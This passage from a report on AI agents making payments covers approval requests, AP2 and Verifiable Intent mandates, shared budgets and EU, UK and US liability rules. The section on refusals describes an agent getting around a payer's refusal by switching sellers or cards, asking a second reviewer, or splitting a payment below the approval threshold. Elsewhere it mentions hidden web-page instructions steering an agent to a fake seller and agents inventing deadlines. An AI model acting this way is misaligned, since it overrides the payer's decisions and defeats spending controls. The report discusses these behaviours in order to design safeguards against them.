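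The law may also rule out paying by default. EU law requires the payer's consent, and a payer who has not seen a request has not consented unless they agreed to such payments earlier. Silence after the Indian notice can count as permission because the customer authenticated the mandate when registering it. A one-off purchase proposed by an agent has no such prior agreement unless the payer gave the agent a mandate. A European issuer would also have to authenticate the payer or find an exemption.

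The strength of these three arguments depends on the payment. The legal argument is decisive for a purchase the payer has never agreed to. The argument about timing matters most for large payments to new payees, where a thief has something to gain. None of the three is strong for a monthly phone bill from the usual company, so the system can reasonably treat silence as approval.

### What a missed payment costs

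The harm from blocking a good payment often has little to do with the amount. If an agent can't pay for a 40-euro parking permit because its owner is in surgery, the owner may get a much larger fine. A hotel may release a room that a traveller had planned a trip around. Sometimes the harm falls on somebody else. If a bank returns a good cheque because the bookkeeper was ill, a supplier waits for its money or an employee goes without wages. A business that considers only its own inconvenience will set *B* too low.

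For many purchases, however, a denial only causes a delay. An agent can order washing powder again tomorrow, and *B* is close to zero as long as there is some left. *B* rises suddenly when the powder runs out or a bill falls due, so a missed request does much more harm if the agent waits until then to ask. If it asks for approval of a bill a week early, the payer can miss several requests without paying a late fee, and the system can safely treat each unanswered request as a denial.

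The agent should also tell the payer what they could lose by not replying. "Approve 460 dollars?" doesn't show whether the seats will be available all month or gone in an hour. A deadline and its consequence, for example that the hotel will release the room at six, help the payer decide which of several requests to answer first. But a manipulated or overeager agent could invent a deadline, so the deadline should preferably come from the seller.

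### Holding the money or the goods

A system can also postpone the decision. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for agents in general, in which software outside the agent intercepts each action and can allow, deny or modify it, require extra approval, or "defer" it. Deferral suspends an action when the available information is insufficient or contradictory. For example, an agent might start to replace passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance hours, which may be legitimate but is hard to judge immediately.

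Waiting is worthwhile if the payer is likely to answer and the delay costs little. Suppose a new agent's household order has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, with the same costs as before. Paying it costs 20 euros on average and denying it costs 9, so denying it is better. If there is an 80 percent chance that the payer will answer by morning and decide correctly, waiting saves 80 percent of the 9 euros, or 7.20 euros, and is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. For an ordinary order with a 0.17 percent chance of fraud, waiting saves at most 27 cents, so it is hardly worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the payer is equally likely to answer good and bad requests.

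The obvious way to make a card payment wait is to leave the issuer's hold on the payer's money in place. With Link, a merchant has up to seven days to collect. After that, the hold expires and the customer pays nothing. If a hotel waited for the guest's confirmation before collecting, the payment would therefore fail closed, because the booking would be cancelled and the money released if the guest did not reply.

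But an ordinary card hold cannot replace the first approval, because it starts only at authorisation. Link, for example, requests authorisation only after the customer has approved the purchase. A hold is more useful when the payer has already given the agent a mandate to reserve things and wants to check the purchase before the money is taken. If the payer is asleep and has agreed to nothing, the seller would have to reserve the goods without a hold on any money, and most sellers will do that only if they expect few buyers to abandon the purchase.

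Holds have drawbacks too. If an agent reserves three hotel rooms at 200 euros each while its owner decides, the owner can't use 600 euros, and two other travellers may find the hotels full. The owner's bank may then decline a grocery order for lack of funds. An agent should therefore keep few holds open at once and release them as soon as it knows it won't need them.

A deferred payment still needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Stripe's 14-day wait and Link's seven-day wait both end without a payment. If the payment instead goes through at the end of the wait, the payer has only gained time to object, as with the Indian notice.

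### After a refusal or an expired request

An expired request, unlike a refusal, is weak evidence of what the payer wants. The agent may reasonably ask once more, after checking that the payer still needs the item and that the first order did not go through. Link's help page advises customers to wait a few minutes and try once more if an agent cannot create a request, and warns that repeated attempts can produce duplicate or stuck requests. An active request may also block new ones, which is inconvenient but prevents an agent from sending the payer many copies.

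After a refusal, the agent should not ask again unless something has changed. Stripe's guide for Link is less strict. It says that after a refusal the agent should tell the customer and not retry "without creating a new request". Read literally, this would let the agent send another request for the same purchase a minute later. If a request expires or is cancelled, the guide allows a new one only if the customer still wants to proceed. It would make sense to apply that condition to refusals as well.

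It is harder to tell how much the payer has refused. A payer who declines two seats in the upper balcony may want better seats, a cheaper night or no concert at all. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting the whole approach. Their participants were approving commands and file changes, not purchases, but the ambiguity is the same. A payment request could offer "not these seats" and "stop looking" as separate answers. If it offers only "deny", the agent should treat that as "stop looking" and ask its owner before it looks for alternatives.

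An agent that is refused a payment can still try to finish its task in other ways. It could order the same seats from another seller, use a different card, or ask a second reviewer who does not know that the first one refused. It could also split a $460 payment into two of $230 to stay below the approval threshold. Software that treats a refusal as an obstacle will look for a way around it, as it would if a website were down, even without any bad intent.

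Telling the agent to respect refusals helps, but it is not enough if the agent has misunderstood the refusal or been manipulated. Errico's specification assumes that the software running the model may be compromised and therefore enforces decisions outside it. For payments, that means the wallet, the bank or the business's account should record and enforce a refusal. Stripe can require approval when the number of requests within a period exceeds a threshold, which would catch some split payments. A stricter system could block further requests for the same item or payee for a day, unless the payer lifts the block. It would still miss a purchase the agent made through another company's wallet, because the two companies do not normally share records of refusals.

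## Consent given in advance through mandates and limits

A payer who doesn't want to approve every purchase can give the agent a mandate. Google, Mastercard and others are designing mandates as signed digital records that shops and payment firms can verify, because an agent that has misunderstood a limit can't reliably tell whether it has kept within that limit. These records suit a single purchase with a price cap, but are less reliable for wishes that a computer can't check, such as "good seats", and for permissions that last for months.

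### Open and closed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open design for recording such consent, in September 2025. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Mandate* that version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases made while the payer is away. They found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own, so most of what is known about AP2 comes from its design rather than its use.

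AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay. It goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the payer's card credentials), the shop's payment processor, and the card network if one is involved. Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, or closed, giving the details of one finished order.

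| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items and shops | The order, as signed by the shop |
| Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | The exact amount, payee and card |

If the payer is present, they see the finished order and approve the closed mandates themselves. If the payer will be absent, they approve open mandates before leaving, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own digital key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent that obtained them could not use them.

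AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the payer to approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model. This screen could belong to a wallet, a bank's app or a separate part of the shopping app. The agent drafts the mandate but cannot sign it for the payer. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in the material an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

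However, the signature treated as the payer's may be someone else's. In one version of AP2, the payer signs the mandate with a credential they hold, and the shop relies on its issuer. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the payer agrees on the company's screen. The record then proves only that the company vouches for the payer's consent, which is weaker evidence if the payer later denies having agreed.

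### Two tickets, field by field

One of AP2's own examples is an agent that buys two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for at most 1,000 dollars. The payer with the 500-dollar limit could give almost the same instruction. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the payer confirms with, for example, a fingerprint. The open mandates might then contain these terms:

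| Field | Value for the tickets | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Line items | Two tickets, from a list of item numbers for the front stalls on Friday or Saturday | Seller |
| Allowed merchants | The ticket seller | Seller |
| Amount range | At most 50,000 cents, in US dollars | Credential provider and network |
| Allowed payees | The ticket seller | Credential provider and network |
| Allowed payment instruments | One of the payer's cards | Credential provider and network |
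| Execution date | Within the next three weeks | Credential provider and network |
| Reference | A link to the open Checkout Mandate | Payment processor |
| Agent's key | The key of this agent | Everyone who receives a mandate |
| Expiry | Three weeks from now | Everyone who receives a mandate |

The payer leaves out the fields for repeat purchases and a running budget because the agent should buy only once. A card payment also doesn't need the field for firms that start bank transfers on the payer's behalf.

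When the tickets go on sale, the purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent chooses two seats at 460 dollars. The seller creates the order and signs it.
2. The agent fills in both closed mandates and signs them. Each contains a hash of the seller's order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
3. The credential provider checks the payment mandates, open and closed, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
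4. The seller receives the token and the checkout mandates. It compares the hash with its latest version of the order and checks the items against the payer's list.
5. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order, and the payment goes to the issuer for authorisation. The agent gets signed receipts from the seller and the processor.

Small changes to the order produce different results:

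| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Booking fees bring the total to 540 dollars | The credential provider refuses, because the total is above the limit. |
| The agent adds insurance as a separate item, for a total of 490 dollars | The amount passes, but the seller refuses because the item is not on the list. |
| The price rises from 460 to 480 dollars after the agent has signed | The seller refuses because the hash no longer matches. The agent can sign again for 480 dollars without asking the payer. |
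| The agent tries to buy a second pair | The agent's own software must not sign. The credential provider and the network may refuse, but AP2 does not oblige them to. |

AP2 checks items very literally. Its matching method counts tickets, so one seat in each of two acceptable sections would pass. A field description elsewhere in the documentation requires exactly one of the acceptable items, which would rule this out. Neither reading guarantees adjacent seats unless the seller offers them as a pair with a single item number.

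The list also requires item numbers, which may not exist when the payer signs if the show is not yet on sale. The payer could leave out the list, but then nothing in the mandate would stop the agent from buying two parking passes from the same seller. AP2 lets a seller bring the payer back to confirm if the request isn't for a specific product, so in its own concert example, a payer who expected not to be asked could easily have to confirm the purchase.

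### What the other systems prove

Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent pay with a tokenised card credential within limits the payer has set (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, a valid credential may show an issuer that the agent can pay, but not necessarily that it should make a particular purchase. Mastercard is adding Verifiable Intent to provide some of that missing evidence.

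*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard maintains and developed with Google, describes a chain of up to three signed layers. The payer's credential provider signs the first, which links a card to a key on the payer's device and lasts about a year. The payer's device signs the second. If the payer is confirming an exact purchase, this layer lasts about 15 minutes and completes the chain. If the payer is delegating to an agent, it contains limits and the agent's key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs a third layer for the finished purchase. This layer lasts about five minutes and has two halves, one for the network and one for the merchant.

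The chain proves that the payer's device approved certain limits and that this agent used them. Software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational. If the payer asks for running shoes in size 9 for under 200 dollars and the agent orders size 6, the payment could still satisfy every enforceable limit, unless the size is part of an item number on an approved list. The specification also does not cover dispute resolution or regulatory compliance.

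Agents that buy for businesses add two difficulties. A purchasing agent might buy data or computing time in hundreds of tiny payments, and Zhang and colleagues consider Agent Pay unsuited to this because the network authorises each payment separately. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer was allowed to commit the company's money. If a junior employee with access to the company's credential signs a mandate for 50,000 dollars, the signature is cryptographically valid, but the employee may have had no authority to sign.

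Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots and web crawlers. The agent signs its messages, and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. The protocol also includes a process for validating the agent's intent, but the signature cannot show what the agent's owner told it. If an approved agent mishears "two tickets" as "ten tickets", its signature is still valid.

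An agent might have to register with several networks before merchants recognise it. Ant International, a payments company, is working with Visa and Mastercard to avoid this. Its chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, said that an agent registered with Ant would not have to register with the other two, Forkast reported.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and two of the alliance's working groups will continue standardising it. The alliance says Verifiable Intent joins the payer's identity, instructions and resulting transaction in one record after a biometric step. The biometric step doesn't show whether the payer read the terms. According to the alliance, EMVCo is drafting a standard format for a digital payment credential that a wallet could hold, and consulted on it until 23 July. One of AP2's examples already uses this type of credential.

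These protections work only at shops that have adopted them. UCP, the shopping protocol behind purchases in Google's Gemini, uses AP2 mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. Otherwise, the payer has to rely on the agent's own settings and the issuer's card controls.

### Which limits a mandate can carry

AP2 has standard fields for most of the limits a payer is likely to want, but each leaves something out.

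| Limit | AP2 field | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | Amount range | Earlier purchases |
| Total spending | Budget | When the money is spent |
| Shop | Allowed merchants and payees | The seller behind a marketplace |
| Product | Line items | Anything the item number does not identify |
| Category | None | |
| Number of purchases | Agent recurrence | The size of each purchase |
| Time | Expiry and execution date | A change of mind before the end date |

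Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate can name a marketplace as a single merchant even though a different company supplies the goods. A payer who trusts the marketplace may never have heard of that company.

Without a category field, a payer who wants to limit an agent to groceries can list either the shops or the acceptable items. A list of supermarkets still allows the agent to buy gift cards and televisions. A list of items would need an item number for every brand of milk the agent might buy, and AP2's item check doesn't support spreading one list over several orders. Developers can define a new kind of limit, but a shop that doesn't recognise it must treat the check as failed, so every new limit will cause refusals until enough shops have added it.

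A monthly allowance is also awkward to set up, because the budget field sets a total for the whole life of the mandate and does not reset. Choosing a monthly frequency doesn't help, since that spaces individual payments a month apart. A payer who wants to allow several purchases totaling up to 300 dollars each month would have to sign a new mandate every month. A single mandate for 3,600 dollars over a year would need one signature instead of 12, but the agent could spend all of it in the first month.

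Confusion over units could also cause errors. AP2 requires whole cents in the amount range, although one of its examples contains 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, and its example is 1000.00. If a developer wrote a 500-dollar budget as 50,000 cents and the credential provider read the number as dollars, the agent could spend 100 times what the payer intended. If a developer entered a 500-dollar maximum as 500 in the amount range, the limit would be five dollars, and somebody would notice the first time the agent tried to pay.

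AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in its examples last one hour. An hour is enough for an agent buying shoes now, but an agent waiting for tickets that go on sale in three weeks needs a mandate that lasts at least that long.

### Budgets that several shops and agents share

A mandate does not change after the payer signs it, but the money left in the budget changes with every purchase. PYMNTS gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. The first purchase costs 70 dollars. If the next two cost 85 and 95 dollars, the total is 250. A fourth purchase of 80 dollars would then exceed the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The shop could not tell from the signed mandate alone that the purchase would exceed the limit.

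AP2 requires whoever evaluates the budget to add up earlier payments under the same mandate. This works if all the payments go through one credential provider. But a payer may have a household agent that uses one wallet and a recipe app that uses another, each with its own mandate. Each wallet would then have a record of only part of the payer's grocery spending.

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for "Intent Services" to address this problem. Merchants, issuers and other authorised participants could use the services to record and look up what a consumer has permitted, and to update its status before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo presents this shared record as a complement to signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent. The signature shows what the payer originally approved, and the shared record would show what remains of it. Finovate similarly says participants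 need to know whether a permission is still valid and how much of it has been used.

EMVCo accepted comments on its proposal until 30 September. The proposal does not require anyone to use the services, but the card networks that own EMVCo, including Visa, Mastercard and American Express, could bring a final version into wide use.

A shared total is not enough if two agents can read it at the same moment. Suppose they share the 300-dollar budget, 250 dollars has been spent, and each wants to spend 40. Both could see 50 dollars left and go ahead, bringing the total to 330 dollars.

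| | The system counts only completed payments | The system also counts reservations |
|---|---|---|
| First agent asks | $250 + $40 = $290, allowed | $290, allowed; $40 reserved |
| Second agent asks before the first payment is complete | $250 + $40 = $290, allowed | $290 + $40 = $330, refused |
| Total spent | $330 | $290 |

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, takes the second approach. It keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include reserved amounts, and it checks and reserves each amount in one step so no other request can come in between.

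If the first agent's order times out without a reply, the system doesn't know whether to keep the 40 dollars reserved. Releasing them too early allows an overspend if the shop completes the order later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, reserve the money before the agent sends the order and tie each reservation to a maximum charge, a receiver and an idempotency key. Spending stayed within budget in the crashes, retries, duplicates and late completions they evaluated. However, the payer can't use money reserved for a lost order until somebody finds out what happened to the order.

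Refunds need a rule too. AP2's budget rule adds each approved amount to the total but does not provide for subtracting refunds. If the payer returns 80 dollars' worth of groceries, the agent may still be 80 dollars closer to its limit. EMVCo includes activities after a purchase in the scope of Intent Services, which might cover refunds. Payment firms would also have to decide whether to pay or refuse when the shared record is unavailable, as they already do when an issuer's system is down.

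### Purchases outside the mandate

In AP2, an order that the mandate does not cover gets the error `invalid_mandate`, which is final for that attempt. If a shop or credential provider doesn't understand a limit, or cannot tell whether the order meets it, the error is `unresolved_constraint` instead. This second error can serve as a signal to bring the payer back to approve the finished order directly.

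The 540-dollar order breaks the limit, so it would probably get the final error. A well-designed agent would compare the total with the limit and ask the payer before sending anything. The payer should then approve this one order for 540 dollars, not raise the limit for the whole mandate. If the payer raised the limit to cover the booking fees and the order fell through, the agent would still have the extra 40 dollars to spend.

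A purchase within the mandate can still lead to a request to the payer. AP2 lets the issuer require a 3DS challenge, and in Europe the issuer must authenticate the payer unless an exemption applies. An absent payer would then have the usual ten minutes or so to respond.

*AESP* has an optional step-up to human review for the first payment an agent makes under a new set of limits. This is a sensible time to ask, because the payer can see how the agent has interpreted the instruction before it repeats any mistake every week. But the review catches little if the first purchase is unusually simple. An agent that buys the right washing powder in March may still choose a poor substitute in April, when the shop has run out.

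### Changing or withdrawing a mandate

A signed mandate remains valid until it expires, so a payer who no longer wants the tickets has to stop it. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let the payer manage active mandates and notify the payer about what it is doing, but does not specify how the payer could manage them through a separate wallet or bank app. The checks AP2 lists cover the signatures, the order details and the limits, but not whether the payer has changed their mind since signing.

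A payer can withdraw consent by telling the agent to stop, but it is safer for the credential provider to enforce the withdrawal, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. The credential provider has to release a payment token before the agent can pay, so it could refuse once the payer has cancelled. With a shared record such as EMVCo's, the merchant could also see the cancellation before accepting an order.

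Even a prompt withdrawal of consent can come too late to stop an order. In Verifiable Intent, the agent's final signature is valid for about five minutes. If the payer cancels one minute after the agent signs, the order may still go through unless the network or the merchant learns of the cancellation first. If it does go through, the payer would have to cancel the order with the merchant.

A new mandate with a lower limit does not restrict an agent's spending while an older mandate with a higher limit is still valid. If a payer signs a mandate for 500 dollars and later signs another for 300, both are valid unless somebody cancels the first, and AP2 lets the agent choose which one to use. Similarly, adding a stricter policy in *AESP* has no effect until the payer removes the more generous one, because *AESP* approves a payment if any one of the agent's active policies allows it. Its designers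 chose this rule so that a payer could, for example, add an emergency allowance to an everyday one.

### When the agent writes the terms

Payers give instructions in ordinary language, and the agent turns them into precise terms. For example, "close to the main stage" might become a list of 40 item numbers. The payer sees the terms on the trusted surface and approves them, but may not know where section 114 is. If the agent has included the upper balcony by mistake, the payer's signature also authorizes buying those seats.

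Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the payer's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent used to prepare it. Under AP2, fixed limits are meant to at least contain the damage. A 500-dollar cap does this by limiting the loss on a bad purchase to 500 dollars, but terms the agent wrote itself, such as the list of seats, offer less protection.

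The meaning can also shift after the payer approves, if one agent passes the task to another. *Intent Security* (2026), a draft for the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, warns that software translates a stated intention into instructions and passes them through several systems, where limits can disappear or drift. For example, "two good seats, preferably on Friday" could lose a little at each step, becoming "two seats on Friday" and then "two seats".

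The trusted surface could make such errors easier to spot by showing the payer's own words next to the terms. For tickets, it could show the acceptable sections on the seller's seating plan. The seller would have to supply the plan, because an agent that has misunderstood the instruction might also draw it wrongly.

### Small payments that each pass

A limit on each purchase does little to control total spending. If a payer allows purchases of up to 50 dollars whenever needed and sets no budget, an agent can make 12 valid purchases of 45 dollars each and spend 540 dollars. A total budget of 500 dollars would block the twelfth purchase.

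Delegation between agents can have the same effect. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, a budget caps what a single permission allows but does not track spending. If an agent gives other agents ten permissions to spend up to 50 cents each, the permissions together allow five dollars, and the software that runs the agents has to enforce any lower total.

A percentage limit on price increases can let the price creep up. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10 percent. If the agent compares each price with the previous one, a 100-dollar subscription can rise by 10 percent at five renewals in a row and reach 161 dollars without the agent ever asking for approval. A fixed ceiling of 110 dollars would prevent this. AP2 can express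 that ceiling as an amount range but has no standard field for a percentage increase, so the agent would have to convert the customer's rule into a fixed amount anyway.

### A valid mandate for an unwanted purchase

A mandate can become outdated even if the agent follows it. In another of Subscription Insider's examples, a customer wants an agent to keep ordering dog food for up to 80 dollars a month. If the vet puts the dog on a different diet, the old food still comes from an approved shop and fits the budget, but the customer no longer wants it.

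An individual draft submitted to the IETF describes a similar problem with financial transactions. An agent may hold a valid mandate to buy shares when the exchange has halted trading, or to pay from a digital wallet that no longer holds enough money. A system can check the exchange's published status and the wallet's balance just before it acts. A ticket seller can likewise report that a concert has moved to another date. But the agent can learn about the dog's diet only from the owner.

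Short expiry periods limit how long such a mistake can last. Under Verifiable Intent's 30-day maximum, the customer would have to renew the dog-food mandate about 12 times a year and could reconsider it each time. A household with five standing instructions would get about 60 renewal requests a year. People may start to confirm these without reading them, and so renew outdated instructions for another 30 days.

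The agent could instead announce each order a day ahead, as Indian issuers must for recurring payments. A customer who reads the notice could then stop an order for the wrong dog food. A day's notice wouldn't work for concert tickets that sell out in minutes, so customers have to remember to withdraw those mandates when their plans change.

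## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment is disputed

A payer who disputes an agent's purchase can try to recover the money from the bank, the merchant or the company that supplies the agent. Payment law mainly governs the claim against the bank, which usually depends on whether the payment was unauthorised, meaning made without the payer's consent. According to Greenwood's *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, no authority has yet settled who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing, so the likely outcomes have to be inferred from laws written for payments made by people, including thieves.

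Suppose the ticket buyer has a limit of 500 euros, and one of four things goes wrong:

1. The agent buys two seats behind a pillar for 460 euros.
2. The agent pays 540 euros for good seats.
3. Hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to pay 460 euros to a fake ticket seller.
4. The agent picks the wrong concert and asks for approval of 460 euros. The payer, who has already had 30 requests that day, confirms without reading.

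### The four cases under current EU law

Under the second Payment Services Directive, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must show that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded. The bank's record that somebody used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

Under Article 74 of the directive, in the text published by Better Regulation, the payer may have to bear up to 50 euros of an unauthorised loss when somebody has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. A payer who breaches the duty to keep credentials safe, intentionally or through gross negligence, bears the whole loss, as the EBA has confirmed.

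The payer probably bears the loss for the seats behind the pillar. The directive requires consent to the payment, and the bank did not agree to check the seats. The payer could complain to the seller, but the usual EU right to cancel an online purchase within 14 days does not cover tickets for a particular date. If the agent ignored an instruction about the seats, the payer may have a contract claim against the company that supplies the agent.

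The 540-euro order is harder to classify. The payer can argue that they consented only to payments of up to 500 euros, so the whole payment was unauthorised. The bank can reply that the payer consented in the agreed form by connecting the card to the agent, and that a limit stored in the agent's settings was not part of that agreement. The payer has a much better case if the bank knew about the limit and could have enforced it.

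If the payment was unauthorised, the refund can depend on how the payer connected the agent. Using a token that the bank issued for the agent keeps the payer's bank password secret. If the payer typed the password into a chat window instead, the bank can argue gross negligence, and the payer may lose all of a 540-euro refund.

In the case of the fake ticket seller, the payment is plainly unauthorised if the criminal extracted the card number from the agent and used it elsewhere. The answer is less clear if the criminal only planted text that changed the agent's choice, because the agent paid with a valid credential and may have stayed within every limit. The bank will compare this to a person who is fooled by a fake shop and approves the payment, which generally counts as authorised. The payer will answer that they never saw the shop and agreed only to pay real ticket sellers.

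The bank's easiest case is a payment that the payer approved without reading the details. The payer authenticated, and the banking app displayed the amount and the payee. Gross negligence hardly matters here, because it only affects who bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, and a payer who admits tapping "confirm" has more or less conceded that the payment was authorised. An inattentive payer therefore loses 460 euros, more than the 50 euros a payer might lose if their card was stolen.

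### What the new EU regulation would change

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace these rules if the European Parliament accepts it. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 (Legal 500, *EU PSD3/PSR*, 2026), and the Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the text by 45 votes to two (The Paypers, 2026). The full Parliament plans to vote on 14 December and can reject or amend the regulation only with an absolute majority of its members.

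The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. The Paypers calculates that if the regulation is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. A dispute over an agent's purchase next summer will still fall under the current directive.

The April 2026 compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would raise the standard of proof. A bank would have to prove that the payer authorised a disputed payment, whereas the directive refers to proving that it was authenticated. A record of strong customer authentication (SCA) would not necessarily be enough evidence. Before deciding against the payer, the bank would also have to ask what led up to the payment and take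 the answer into account. The payer could then explain that the disputed request was the 31st of the day, although the text doesn't specify how much weight this should carry.

For the 540-euro order, the most useful change is a right to set spending limits with the bank, per payment or per period. The bank must not execute a payment above the limit. If the payer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless the payer has shortened the delay or opted out of it. The delay would slow down an agent that tried to persuade its owner to raise the limit. A limit set only in the agent's settings would not have these protections.

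The April text also classifies a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the payer's consent. This covers a criminal who alters an order, but it is less clear whether it covers the payer's own agent, because the text doesn't specify whether software that exceeds its instructions, or the company running it, counts as a third party.

Consumers manipulated by someone pretending to be their payment provider would get a full refund even though they authorised the payment, provided they report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police and were not grossly negligent. This right would not cover payments to the fake ticket seller. It might also not cover a fake bank message that only the agent reads, since the text requires that the consumer was manipulated. The payer might do better under another rule, which requires a bank to suspend the payment or bear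 the loss if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. An unusual payment alone is not enough reason.

A separate refund right covers some authorised card payments and direct debits. The payer can claim the money back within eight weeks if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. Suppose a payer gives a supermarket a mandate for up to 300 euros, usually spends 80, and is charged 240 after the agent misreads a recipe. The payer would argue that the charge was far above earlier orders, and the bank would argue that it was within the ceiling. A high ceiling means the payer is interrupted less often, as with the grocery order under dynamic linking, but it also weakens this claim. The bank's contract can exclude the right in some cases, such as when the payer gave consent directly to the bank.

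A payer would bear none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if either side's provider had used an exemption from SCA, which could produce an odd result. In the earlier example of ten purchases of 25 euros, nine went through under the low-value exemption. If all ten were outside the payer's instructions, the payer would have a good claim to a refund for the nine they never saw but a weak one for the purchase they approved.

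The text also gives more guidance on gross negligence, which it describes as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping credentials next to the card in a form that others can easily read. Courts should consider how new and complex the fraud was and whether the provider gave the payer clear, specific warnings. A line saying "check before you approve", repeated on every request, would not be very specific.

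### The UK asks whether an agent is a tool

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented the same EU directive, so the four cases begin much the same way there. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), says three provisions interact when an agent exceeds its authority. One establishes consent, another requires the payer to follow the issuer's terms, and the third allocates liability for unauthorised payments.

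For the 540-euro order (or its equivalent in pounds), a court would first have to decide whether the payer's instruction covered that amount. If it did, the payment was authorised and the bank owes no refund. If it didn't, the bank normally has to refund the payer, but it may look at whether the payer broke the card's terms. An issuer that bans agents could argue that a customer who knowingly used one broke the terms intentionally and should bear the whole loss. The customer could reply that the law requires such terms to be proportionate, and that banning every agent, however safe, is disproportionate.

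Dowden sees the main difficulty as working out whether the agent exceeded its authority, which must be done before anyone can allocate the loss. This is hard when the instruction is as vague as "good seats, not too expensive".

In his Mansion House speech in July 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey asked whether an AI agent is a tool, with its owner liable for everything it does. A human agent who exceeds the authority given by a principal generally becomes responsible for the result, but software has no legal personality and cannot repay anyone. If an AI agent is a tool, it no longer matters whether it exceeded its authority, and the payer bears the loss in the first two cases and perhaps the third. Bailey noted that owners might then restrict their agents in ways that run against the direction of AI development.

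Treating an AI agent as the payer's tool fits badly with a service that a company runs and updates. The payer cannot inspect the agent's model as they could a hammer, and the company can change it overnight. Calling the agent a tool should settle what the payer owes the bank, but it should not excuse the company that made it. The payer would have to pursue that company separately.

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the current regulations may not fully accommodate agents and asks, in Question 15, whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). In a separate plan for AI in financial services, the Treasury gave high priority to legal rules and dispute mechanisms that assign responsibility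 when agents transact. It wants industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislating.

The government has decided to remove the SCA requirements from the 2017 regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write rules that focus more on outcomes. The FCA could then design authentication for agents, which could change what an approval proves. At present, a payer who authenticates a remote payment has been shown the amount and the payee. If the FCA let one approval cover a month of purchases, a bank could produce evidence of that approval in every dispute, but it would be much weaker evidence that the payer agreed to any particular purchase.

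### Regulation E and the meaning of "person"

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who pay by debit card or bank transfer. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised.

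For people, the exclusion is strict. If a woman lends her nephew a debit card to buy a 20-dollar pizza and he withdraws 300 dollars, the bank can generally treat the withdrawal as authorised, even though he exceeded her instructions.

Lawyers differ on how firmly this reasoning covers software. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers the position between the customer and the bank largely settled, and makes no distinction between giving credentials to a human and to an AI. A white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, is more cautious, warning that consumers may be liable for their agents' costly mistakes.

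The argument for the consumer rests on the word "person". Regulation E defines it as a natural person or an organisation, in the text carried by Lexaris, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is not a person, the consumer has not given the card to a person, and the exclusion should not apply. However, the main definition also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated the transfer. There are at least three ways to fill that gap:

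| Who initiated the transfer? | Consequence under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The consumer, using the agent as a tool | The transfer is not unauthorised, so the consumer bears the loss. |
| The company that runs the agent | The company is a person, but the consumer gave it access. The exclusion applies, and the consumer bears the loss. |
| A criminal who manipulated the agent | The criminal is a person to whom the consumer gave nothing. The transfer is arguably unauthorised, and the bank bears most of the loss. |

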